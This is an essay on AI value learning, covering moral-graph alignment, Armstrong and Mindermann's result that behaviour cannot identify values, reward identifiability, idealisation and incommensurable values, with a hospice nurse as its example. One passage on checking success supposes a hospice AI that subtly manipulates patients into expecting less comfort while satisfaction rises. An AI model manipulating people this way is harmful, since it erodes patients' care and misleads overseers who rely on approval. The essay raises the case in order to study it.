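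One defence of alignment proposals without a fixed target is that they require less agreement. People who disagree about a great deal can still agree that an assistant shouldn't lie to patients, which is much easier than agreeing on a scale that ranks every outcome for everyone. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, groups that can't agree can each run their own, so two hospices could follow different standards. Separate systems don't help when a father and daughter disagree about a single message. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that their method can't resolve conflicts that are really about power, and they suggest separate models or a vote for those cases.

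Leaving users to correct the model creates a different imbalance. In the workshops, participants with more technical experience were more ready to correct it, and one participant had no interest in learning to write better prompts. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that participation should be optional and that developers must remain responsible for the harm their systems do. Optional participation is fair to people who would rather not do the work, but it gives those with more time and skill more influence on the system.

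### Does "wiser" bring back the ideal observer?

People can judge which of two values is wiser without a perfect standard or a perfectly wise judge. A patient, for example, can tell that one nurse handles fear better than another without having any idea of the perfect nurse. Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish their method from Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition because, in the moral graph, actual people make each comparison and anyone can inspect it.

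That partly answers the objection, but the definition of "wiser" has a gap. A nurse who used to wait until patients were ready might join the blunt hospice and, after a year, give everyone the number at once and feel no need to wait. She now chooses by a new value and no longer needs the old one, as the definition requires. The change fails to make her wiser only if the new value doesn't capture what was important about waiting, and her colleagues would say it does. If they supplied the judgements, the graph would have an arrow pointing towards bluntness.

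The method depends on people being able to tell learning from mere change, as would any attempt to construct Railton's Lonnie-Plus. The graph's advantage is that people judge one small step at a time and leave a record that others can dispute. That advantage might not hold on a larger scale. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent system could one day add new values and arrows for humans to check, but people might approve every arrow in a long chain and still be appalled by the value at the end.

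### Checking success without a target

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game, a researcher can measure how far the robot's estimate is from θ, the parameters of the human's reward function, because the researcher set θ. Nobody can do this for a real person, such as a nurse. Even a team that believes in a fixed target has to test its system against more human judgements, which may contain the same mistakes as the ones it trained on. A team that gives up the target therefore loses less in practice than it seems to.

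Some checks on an AI system don't need a fixed target. A hospice can test whether its system ever gives a prognosis to a patient who has asked not to hear it. With a moral graph, an auditor could trace an answer back to the values behind it and the people who expressed them. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors also recommend formal systems of argument, which could be used to check whether a model's moral conclusions follow from premises people accept. They grant that people would ultimately have to judge those systems too, as they do logic and probability theory.

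Approval is a less reliable check. The 89% in the American study were judging their value's place in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet reported on a model trained on that graph. Even approval of a finished system could mislead, and Edelman and colleagues leave open how to distinguish real help with a moral decision from subtle manipulation. If the hospice's system gradually taught patients to expect less comfort, complaints would fall and satisfaction might rise. The hospice would be more likely to notice this if it also asked people the system had not influenced, such as nurses from elsewhere, and compared their judgements with what its own patients had said before the system arrived.

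## Does behaviour reveal a single set of values?

Even the proposals that give up a fixed target depend on inferring what people care about from what they do and say. People routinely make such inferences about one another. A relative who sees the night nurse sit down with a frightened man will say that she wants to comfort him, and will probably be right. A value learner has to reach the same conclusion from a record of what happened.

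The best-known argument that no record is enough comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They start from the fact that values don't produce actions by themselves. A person also has to get from what they value to what they do, and may do this well or badly. Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever makes this connection a planner. It takes in a reward function, R, and gives out a policy, π, which says what the person would do in every situation. A planner p and a reward function R together explain someone's behaviour if

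p(R) = π

An observer can at best learn π, and has to infer both p and R from it.

### One tactful answer, three explanations

Suppose the nurse only ever has to choose whether to answer a patient tactfully or bluntly, and she always answers tactfully. She may value tact, scoring a tactful answer 1 and a blunt one 0, and choose the higher score. She may value bluntness, scoring a tactful answer −1 and a blunt one 0, and choose the lower score. Or she may value neither, score both at 0, and answer tactfully from habit. All three explanations predict a tactful answer every time.

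Watching the nurse for longer wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and they prove that for any reward function, some planner would turn it into that behaviour. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs her actual policy.

Occasional lapses don't settle the matter either. In the noisy-rational model, the nurse chooses each answer with a probability proportional to exp(β × R). If β is 1 and she values tact, she answers tactfully about 73% of the time. Now make β −1, so that she tends to choose the worse option, and reverse her scores. Because

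(−β) × (−R) = β × R

the exponentials are the same, and she still answers tactfully 73% of the time. Researchers normally stipulate that β is positive, but her choices can't justify the stipulation. Doubling β and halving R makes no difference either, so her choices alone can't separate how much she cares from how reliably she acts on it.

A system that only copied the nurse would be tactful under all three explanations. But researchers often want a system to do more than copy people. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the aim as finding a utility function that a system could pursue more capably than people can. If such a system took the nurse to value bluntness, it would be blunt with every patient.

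*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that this kind of ambiguity can be harmless in physics, because if two theories make exactly the same predictions, a physicist can use either. Two accounts of the nurse's values can also make the same predictions about her, but they imply opposite actions for a machine. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and the system has no idea which answer she values, it could lose up to 2 by choosing wrongly. Choosing by coin toss limits its expected loss to 1, and no other policy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind, that whatever an ignorant agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

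### Preferring the simplest explanation

The explanation that the nurse values bluntness and always fails at it sounds contrived, and a preference for simple explanations might rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that predicts everything the nurse would do is a million bits long. Any correct pair of planner and reward function must be at least about that long, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the same predictions.

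The habit explanation is hardly longer than this minimum, since it consists of the prediction program and a brief instruction to ignore rewards. Another explanation, almost as short, gives a reward of 1 to whatever she would do and 0 to everything else, and has her choose the highest reward, which implies that she has never made a mistake. Reversing both the values and the planner also adds very little to any explanation, because it takes only two minus signs.

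These results hold for any programming language that can express such simple operations briefly. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest, but that would build the answer into the language. The sensible explanation would say what the nurse values and how tiredness or fear affects her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much longer than the others, but they don't prove this, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible", and having one would probably solve the original problem.

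Their evidence for the conjecture is that human irrationality is complex. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. When researchers asked about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants gave different answers about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible explanation of the nurse would therefore contain information about both her and whoever was judging her.

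Explanations that are about equally simple can still differ widely in probability. A standard way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so if reversing the nurse's values took ten extra bits, the reversed explanation would be about a thousand times less likely. But an instruction to choose the lowest score takes no more bits than an instruction to choose the highest, and which set of scores takes fewer bits to write down may depend on the language. If the conjecture is right, the same rule also counts heavily against the sensible explanation, because thousands of extra bits about her biases would make it vastly less probable than an explanation based on sheer habit.

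### What unlimited data can and cannot settle

Designers can rule out the reversed and habit explanations by assuming that people choose noisily but better than at random. Some ambiguity still remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much remains for each common source of data, given unlimited data.

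One change that the nurse's conduct could never reveal is called potential shaping:

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ gives each state a number, and γ sets how much less later rewards count. Suppose a reward an hour from now counts for 90% of its value. One reward function gives the nurse nothing for telephoning the man's daughter and 20 when the daughter arrives an hour later, so the call is worth 18. Another gives her 9 for the call and 10 for the arrival, which also makes the call worth 18. If the daughter never comes, the second function deducts 1 for every hour of waiting, and over time this cancels the 9. The same actions are always best under both functions, so nobody could tell from the nurse's conduct whether she values the call itself or only the visit.

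This ambiguity often doesn't matter. Skalse and colleagues stress that it is a problem only if the reward functions that fit the data lead to different results in the designers' intended use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point.

The difference between two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can matter a great deal when circumstances change. Suppose that hearing the number relieves half the patients and distresses the other half. A reward function that gives 10 for relief and −10 for distress averages zero, as does one that gives nothing for either, so the nurse would act the same way under both. If the hospice then hires a counsellor and 90% of patients feel relieved, the first function averages 8 and the second still averages zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on outcomes in this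 way, data from one environment may put no limit on the expected rewards of actions that have different effects in another.

Comparisons between two pieces of behaviour can reveal more, and imperfect raters are the most informative. A rater who never makes a mistake shows only which option is better, but a system can use the Bradley-Terry formula to work out how much better it is from how often a noisy rater makes mistakes. With unlimited comparisons of this kind and a known β, the system could learn the reward for everything that can happen. But people's mistakes would have to follow the formula exactly, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely.

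People's choices reveal less about their values when they are still learning what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that if an observer assumes only that a learner's average error shrinks towards zero, the learner's choices in general reveal only the preferred action in each situation, not how the other actions rank. If the observer assumes noisy rationality, they can bound the error in the inferred rewards. The paper acknowledges that this assumption doesn't fit people with limited abilities, because a perfectly noisy-rational learner would have to estimate every action's value correctly.

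Economists have faced the same difficulty for decades when inferring preferences from choices over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey economists' methods alongside those of machine learning. They report a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards up to a constant. They also report that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward function that remains possible. A study of people reading serial fiction fixed the scale by assuming instead that giving up on a story has a reward of zero.

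Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that used these methods to infer route preferences from 110 million trips, improving the overall quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. This is good evidence that a machine can learn people's goals when the goals are fairly narrow and people pursue them competently. It doesn't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because all these methods assume that people are trying to get what they value. Observing the nurse at a second hospice would help a designer who already assumed this, but it wouldn't rule out a planner that reversed her values in both places.

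### Going on from a finite record

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows everything the nurse would do, which no real log could show. Wittgenstein's pupil, who wrote 1004 after 1000, had followed the teacher's rule until then. Philosophers who apply Wittgenstein's later work to AI alignment argue that the same difficulty affects every instruction to a machine, however formal its language.

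One of their examples is the order to leave the room and not leave it, which Wittgenstein discussed in his lectures on mathematics. Most people would be stuck, and he thought this was because nobody had taught them a use for the order. A group could learn to obey it by staying in their chairs and letting their minds wander. On this analysis, people could follow the words of an instruction in different ways, but they usually follow them in the same way because they have similar psychology, belong to the same groups and share a culture.

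This matters in new situations. Suppose a chess player has a minute for each move, accidentally knocks over some pieces and spends part of the minute putting them back. The organisers can make a rule about whether that time counts, but the new rule will have gaps too. Similarly, a hospice that has always answered patients when they ask may admit a man whose only interpreter is the daughter who wants the number kept from him. A system could agree with every earlier decision in the log and still do something that would horrify the staff.

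The philosophers therefore think listing exceptions or desirable outcomes will never be enough. They suggest showing a machine how people with different backgrounds carry out the same instruction in many settings, and telling it when its own attempts are satisfactory. They admit that this cannot settle a completely new case, where people may not yet agree on what counts as a mistake.

Neither the number series nor their argument shows that a machine can't learn from examples. The philosophers define alignment by what a machine does, whatever goes on inside it. A machine that handled new cases as good nurses do would count as aligned, even if nobody had separated the nurses' values from their planners. But that definition gives designers no way to build a system that does better than the nurses, and they wanted a reward function in order to build one.

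### Asking people and looking inside them

An obvious way to find out why the nurse sat down is to ask her. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. Communication does help, since the nurse can say that the man looked frightened, which a log of her movements would not include.

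But speech is also behaviour, so a complete policy includes everything the nurse would say. A planner that could reverse her values in action could also reverse them in speech. To use her answer as evidence, a designer has to assume that she generally knows what she values and says so truthfully. This assumption is sensible but sometimes false. Yudkowsky's Fred, for example, planned a murder out of hatred but sincerely gave a better motive for it.

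*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure, so a machine can infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. If the nurse values her patients' trust and knows that lies would destroy it, she probably values honesty too. Such inferences could help a system in situations it has never observed, but they assume that people's values fit together rationally, which the nurse's behaviour can't prove.

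The blog post *Humans aren't agents* doubts that people have a single set of wants to infer. It describes a thermostat that seems to want the whole house warm. If someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing about it and then seems to want only the ground floor warm. It really wants neither, because describing it as wanting something is just a convenient way to predict its behaviour in certain conditions. The post makes the same claim about people, who would seem to want fresh fruit in their ancestors' environment and seem to want Doritos in this one.

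A commenter replied that people, unlike thermostats, ask themselves what they actually want. This is a good objection, because someone can eat the Doritos and wish they hadn't. The post's author answered that introspection is better at producing words than a utility function. Even if people report their wishes accurately, an observer still has to decide whether the wish or the eating shows what they value.

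Another post, *The AI is the model*, questions the division between values and planning. Someone who wants to go to the gym has a concept of a gym, and a machine would need much of that person's way of seeing the world to understand that desire. The post concludes that designers shouldn't expect to extract "human values" as a separate object. This is close to McDowell's view that a kind person's concern and her way of seeing a situation are inseparable. If this is right, no pair of planner and reward function is the true one, even though many pairs predict behaviour correctly.

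Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside a person might help identify their values. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet, either because she wants his money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and judges from his confidence that he probably will. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could see whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is above or below 50%.

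The programmer would have to know that the number labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. Brain activity comes without labels, and neuroscientists largely work out what it represents by relating it to what people do and say. They might still be able to use it to tell whether a nurse is comparing two answers or acting on habit, which they couldn't tell from her choices alone. Even if they found that the brain rates all options on one scale, as some people believe, a high rating might indicate a craving that the person wishes they didn't have.

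### Psychology or value judgement?

People still interpret one another successfully. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A designer could build such assumptions into a machine. The theorem shows only that behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to recover values, and leaves open whether anyone could recover them with the right assumptions.

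If the assumptions belong to ordinary psychology, researchers could discover them and give them to a system with no ethical outlook of its own, and human values could still be a recoverable target. If the assumptions are value judgements, someone has to take an ethical position before drawing any conclusions from the evidence, much as practice-based accounts maintain.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's claim that no one can derive what ought to be from what is, a claim that Spizzirri also uses against value learning. The comparison is loose, because what the nurse values is a fact about her, even if she values the wrong things. A historian can likewise establish, without approving of cruelty, that a tyrant valued it.

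The assumption that people generally pursue what they value is better understood as part of what the word "value" means than as an empirical finding. If the nurse never sought bluntness, never defended it and never regretted its absence, there would be no reason to call it one of her values. No observation of behaviour could confirm the assumption against the reversed explanation. Nor does evolution help, because natural selection depends on what creatures do, and a creature with reversed values and a reversed planner would do the same things. The assumption isn't a moral judgement either, so a designer can use it to rule out the reversed explanation without taking an ethical position.

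Psychologists can discover a great deal from people's behaviour. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people learn what others value, reports that a model can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself and reliably estimate its own uncertainty. Psychologists could also measure how much blunter a nurse becomes at the end of a double shift.

The same measurements could not show that her rested answers express her values and her tired ones are mistakes. Usually this isn't in doubt, because the nurse would say so herself. But suppose she avoids a patient who reminds her of her dying father. One colleague thinks fear is keeping her from the care she wants to give, while another thinks she is rightly protecting herself. The colleagues may agree about everything she has done and felt, but disagree about how much a nurse owes to her patients and how much to herself. A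 system that had to classify her behaviour as a lapse or a choice would be taking a side. In such cases the practice-based view seems right, because the assumption the system needs is a value judgement.

The best reply for a defender of the fixed target is that the nurse should decide, since what she would say about her own conduct is another fact about her. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. The nurse might attribute her conduct to fear in one conversation and to self-protection in the next, and she may feel that she is gradually finding out which it was. *We don't know our own values* observes that people can think they are learning about something whether or not there is a fact to learn.

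## Would full information and reflection lead to one answer?

A nurse who can't tell whether fear or self-protection keeps her away from a patient may hope to find out with more information and time to think. Theories that idealise people rely on a similar assumption. Michael Smith's theory requires all fully rational agents to converge, and Railton's requires at least that Lonnie's own reflection would lead to one answer. If a person's reflection could lead to several answers, a machine with complete information about her as she is now still could not determine which one to aim for.

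Loeb rejects full-information theories but sees their appeal. When people learn more and come to want something different, the change often looks like progress, and the new information seems to be the cause.

### One set of facts, many presentations

Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, which confronts a person's desires with facts and logic, is supposed to be value-free. Velleman objects that people can take in the same fact as a sentence, a statistic or a picture, and that each form may lead them to want something different. Someone has to choose the presentation, and if they choose the one that seems fairest, the process is no longer value-free.

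McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, found that wording the same information differently can change people's choices. They asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read the chances of surviving each treatment, and others read the same figures as chances of dying. Of those who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about death. The wording affected doctors no less than patients.

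Anyone who sees both versions can work out that they are equivalent, so more reflection might remove this effect. But arithmetic can't show that a paragraph about a man's last week is equivalent to a film of it. A person could study both and still have to decide how far to trust the feelings the film produced.

### Lives that one mind cannot compare

The difficulty grows when the options are whole lives. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. To compare lives properly, a fully informed self would have to know what each life is like for the person living it, and it is hard to see how one mind could do that.

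A fully informed self might live each possible life one after another. Suppose one life belongs to a woman who never leaves the valley where she was born and never wonders about anywhere else. A self that arrives there after forty years as a diplomat can't experience the valley as she does, because it remembers what lies outside. It might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. It would then remember what the diplomat and the valley woman each thought of the other's way of life, and would need some further standpoint from which to choose between their opinions. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel says that the limits full-information theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

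Some comparisons are still possible. Almost anyone can tell that either life is better than forty years in a dungeon. Sobel's argument is strongest for good lives that form very different people, and a theory of well-being could leave such lives unranked.

Rosati asks why a person should listen to her fully informed self. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, illustrates the worry with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self must be able to empathise to understand how this hurts them. But if the person has little empathy, she may not care what her fully informed self wants for her. Norlin compares her to a person who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of herself would order chocolate pie.

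Under Railton's formula, Lonnie-Plus has to say what he would want if he were in Lonnie's place, so he can't simply impose his own tastes. That protection doesn't help if becoming Lonnie-Plus has changed what he cares about on Lonnie's behalf. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis replying to Rosati, points out that a person's ideals are among her motivations too. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, the adviser's empathy matches something she already cares about. But if she has no such wish, Rosati's objection stands.

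Rosati also doubts that the adviser could exist. Someone choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that it would have no character of its own with which to prefer either. Norlin replies that she shows only that such a being is hard to imagine. He adds that her objections apply to theories that require knowing everything about one's options, and that she might accept a theory based on everything a person is capable of knowing. But what a person can take in may depend on what has already happened to her.

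### The same experiences in a different order

Railton accepted that a series of small changes would lead to one fully informed self only if their order made no difference. Suppose a hospice manager has money either for more night staff, so that someone can sit with the dying, or for extra beds, so that people waiting at home can come in. She gives company at the bedside a weight from 0 to 1. She will hire the staff if the weight is above 0.5 and buy the beds if it is below. The weight starts at exactly 0.5.

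A night beside a dying patient moves her halfway from wherever she is towards 1. A day answering calls from families on the waiting list moves her halfway towards 0.

Bedside, then calls: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375, so she buys the beds.

Calls, then bedside: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625, so she hires the staff.

In both cases she ends up with the same experiences and facts, and she has made no mistake in reasoning. However long she kept alternating, w would swing between about one third and two thirds, and her decision would change each time. Averaging the two results gives 0.5, which leaves her without a decision.

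Order wouldn't matter if the night always added 0.1 to w and the day always subtracted 0.2. Psychologists would have to determine which pattern is closer to real people. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and other people moral dilemmas in different orders, and found that order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as anyone else's. Order still affected the philosophers in a later experiment that encouraged them to reflect before answering. These experiments show that training in ethics doesn't make people immune to order effects, but they used only a few dilemmas in one sitting, so they can't show where years of reflection would lead.

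### Choosing a way to idealise

Someone could try to solve the manager's problem by naming the right order. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what could make any such choice right. He questions the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it.

David Enoch had already raised a related problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). People check a watch's battery because they want the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, they would have no reason to check. Similarly, someone who thinks a person's attitudes create value seems to have no reason to improve those attitudes before relying on them.

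Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, considers this kind of criticism. One of his examples is a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. A subjectivist can say that she wants the marriage she imagines, and that she needs information to find out whether she wants the one she would get. This is a good reason to correct her beliefs about her options, but not to make her calmer, more impartial or more consistent, which most idealisers also want.

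Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. One is to find a procedure that is best whatever the person happens to think, and full information is the obvious candidate. But a fully informed being might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can say only that they are a bit like happiness. Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have found something precious or gone badly wrong, and on the view in question no independent fact about value could settle which. Information also doesn't determine how to resolve a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake.

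Another way is to use the procedure that the person favours now. But the manager may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the money, and she may favour a bad method. Some people, for example, would happily settle their opinions early and never learn anything that disturbed them.

The remaining option is to use the procedure she would favour after idealisation, but this is circular. Many procedures would also pass this test, because people tend to approve of how a procedure has changed them. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would call it insight.

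### Living with several endpoints

A defender of idealisation can accept that reflection has a range of possible results. Neither of the manager's two routes ends with her spending the money on a fountain for the car park, so that would still be a mistake by her own standards. Carlsmith thinks this may be enough for many purposes. Most people's possible idealised selves would presumably all reject a life devoted to eating bricks, even if they disagreed about much else. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes a similar attitude to AI. It aims at a changing collection of goals that many different people and organisations pursue, without assuming that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

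Designers could also rely only on what every reasonable procedure has in common. *Position* (2026) looks for common ground in means instead of ends. Accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules improve the chances of achieving almost any set of goals, so the paper proposes these as a minimum and leaves the rest to pluralism. Anyone can check accuracy today, which isn't possible for a claim about humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

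Honesty fits this argument less well. *Position* concedes that idealised people might endorse some kindly deception, but says that a system should refuse to deceive even then. The dying man's daughter wants to spare him the number, and a lie would serve that goal. A rule against lying to him may be right, but it can't be justified by its usefulness to her goal. Once the floor overrides what some people would want on reflection, it needs a moral defence.

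Carlsmith prefers to let the person choose. He treats idealised selves as advisers to consult, trust to different degrees or reject. If he learned that he would become someone like Voldemort under conditions he had thought ideal, he could refuse to follow that self. He thinks some choices help to make a person who they are, and that no earlier fact makes those choices correct.

This avoids the search for a perfect procedure, but it gives up much of what made idealisation attractive to value learning. A machine might predict which procedure the manager would pick if asked on Monday morning. If she would pick a different one on Friday night, the prediction doesn't settle which answer has authority, and the machine would have to leave the choice to her.

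### Options that nobody can rank

One person might reach different rankings of her values, or she might reflect perfectly well and find no ranking. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that people's ultimate ends are many and can conflict, so that more liberty may mean less equality or less security. He rejected the old belief that all genuine goods must fit together in a final harmony. If he was right, an ideal observer would see the conflict more clearly than anyone else but would still have to give something up.

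Berlin's pluralism doesn't by itself show that options are incomparable. Shoppers compare meals by taste and price every day, though these are different values. The case for incomparability usually rests on the small-improvement argument. The blog post *Parity of Value* (2007) presents the philosopher Ruth Chang's version, which compares the creative genius of Mozart and Michelangelo.

The argument also works for a nurse choosing between a hospice job, A, and a job teaching student nurses, B. After careful thought, she judges that neither is better. The hospice then offers a slightly higher salary, which turns A into A+. She makes three judgements:

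1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If the two jobs were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. The extra money doesn't settle the choice for her, so the jobs were not equal.

If we give each job x a single number u(x), with higher numbers for better jobs, no choice of numbers can match all three of her judgements. The first judgement requires u(A) = u(B), and the second requires u(A+) > u(A). Together these give u(A+) > u(B), which contradicts the third.

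A reward model trained on comparisons has the same difficulty. Suppose that over many similar choices she picks A over B half the time and A+ over A 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the odds, 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, and so predicts that she will pick A+ over B 90% of the time. If she picks A+ over B only about half the time, no set of scores can fit all three results.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability. He also thought that refusing to compare some things is part of valuing them. Many people would be indignant at an offer of money to give up a friend, and Raz argued that someone prepared to name a price doesn't understand friendship. An observer who recorded the refusal as a very high price would misunderstand it.

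Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives more ordinary cases, such as an afternoon at a museum and a hike in the woods, or careers in accounting and skydiving. She thinks people can compare these. Her argument starts with Talentlessi, a very bad composer who is clearly less creative than Michelangelo. She then imagines a series of composers from Talentlessi to Mozart, each slightly better than the last. She thinks it implausible that one small musical improvement could make a composer no longer comparable with Michelangelo. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par".

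In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang describes her case as an argument by elimination. One possibility she has to rule out is ignorance, since the nurse may not know which job is better. Another is vagueness, which the philosopher John Broome favours. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that A+ is better than B. In later work Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument is consistent with vagueness and that she needs a separate argument against it. Vagueness may also explain her chain of composers, because vague words cause trouble in a long series of small steps.

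A value learner can treat ignorance as different from parity, incomparability and vagueness without settling the dispute among those three. If the nurse is merely ignorant, more evidence could reveal her ranking, but on the other accounts there is no complete ranking to find.

### A target with gaps in it

Several utility functions used together can represent such judgements. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed utility theory without assuming that people can rank everything, and later economists extended it. On one version, an option is better only if every function scores it higher. Suppose the hospice job rates 7 for patient care and 4 for time at home, while the teaching job rates 4 and 7. The nurse's values allow any weight on patient care from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on time at home. A small improvement adds 0.2 to each of the hospice job's ratings, and a large one adds 1.

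| Option | Score with weight 0.4 on care | Score with weight 0.6 on care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospice | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Hospice, small improvement | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Hospice, large improvement | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Teaching | 5.8 | 5.2 |

The slightly improved hospice job ranks above the original under both weights, but above teaching under only one. The greatly improved job ranks above teaching under both. The set therefore reproduces all three of her judgements and explains why a large enough raise would settle her choice.

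This reply is a strong defense of the fixed target. A target can have gaps in definite places, and a system could learn the whole set of functions instead of just one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that assistants should respect such gaps when they help people choose. But the set needs exact limits, and there may be no fact about the nurse's psychology that makes the lowest weight 0.4 rather than 0.39. The reply also treats Raz's friend as someone with unusual weights, when he is refusing to weigh at all.

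A system that acts on an incomplete ranking needs a further rule. If the nurse held A+, she might swap it for B, since neither is better, then swap B for A for the same reason, and end up with a plainly worse job than the one she started with. She can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up, but that rule comes from outside the ranking.

Reflection can still help where values have no common scale. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, refining one's values is beneficial in expectation, much as gathering information about the world is. It also proves that refinement can resolve some dilemmas between incommensurable values without putting them on one scale. The agent treats its options and valuations as provisional. For example, a nurse torn between telling the man and waiting might notice that she could ask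 him how much he wants to know, which may serve both candour and kindness. The theorems assume that thinking takes negligible time and effort, and they don't imply that everyone who refines their values will end up with the same ones.

### How far people agree now

Evidence about people's actual values helps us judge whether to expect agreement. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website to ask visitors whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. The scenarios varied nine features, including the number of people, their age and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

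The strongest overall preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster that included many Asian countries. In another, which included much of Latin America, people had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. Respondents volunteered and were disproportionately young, male and educated, so the sample doesn't represent whole populations. They also had to choose an outcome, even if they thought neither was better.

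Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for agreement across 60 societies about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. In anthropologists' records, their coders found 962 passages that showed whether people judged the behaviour good or bad, and in 961 of them people judged it good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody.

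In *Moral Universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies. They used software to search for words associated with each of the seven values, and found most of the values in most societies, across every region. The larger sample makes it less likely that the original result came from an unusual selection of societies. But counting words is weaker evidence of approval than reading a passage, because a text may discuss bravery without saying that anyone admires it.

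These results make it hard to argue that human moralities have nothing in common, but people who agree that seven things are good can still rank them differently. A manager with one free bed and a cousin on the waiting list may believe in both family loyalty and fairness, as almost any manager elsewhere would, and still not know whom to admit. The regional differences in the Moral Machine are largely differences in ranking. People everywhere tended to care about the young, but they varied in how much weight they gave this against other things.

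Philosophers have spent more time than most people reflecting on such conflicts. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 philosophers answered. About 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% towards deontology, which gives duties and rights a central place, and 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Respondents could choose more than one. About 63% would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, while 13% would not. About 22% would push a man off a footbridge to save the five, while 56% would not.

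The survey shows that years of professional argument haven't produced agreement on the main theories, but not that fully informed philosophers would disagree. Philosophers have limited time, incomplete facts and reputations to protect, and most of those in the survey belong to a few related academic traditions. Some moral disputes may also rest on disagreements about non-moral facts, as when people oppose a policy because they expect it to fail. Smith can point to disagreements that argument has already narrowed. Better evidence would come from a study that gave people with opposed views the same information and long discussion, then checked whether their rankings became more alike. The study would also have to separate the effect of good reasons from the pressure to conform.

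### Learning where values came from

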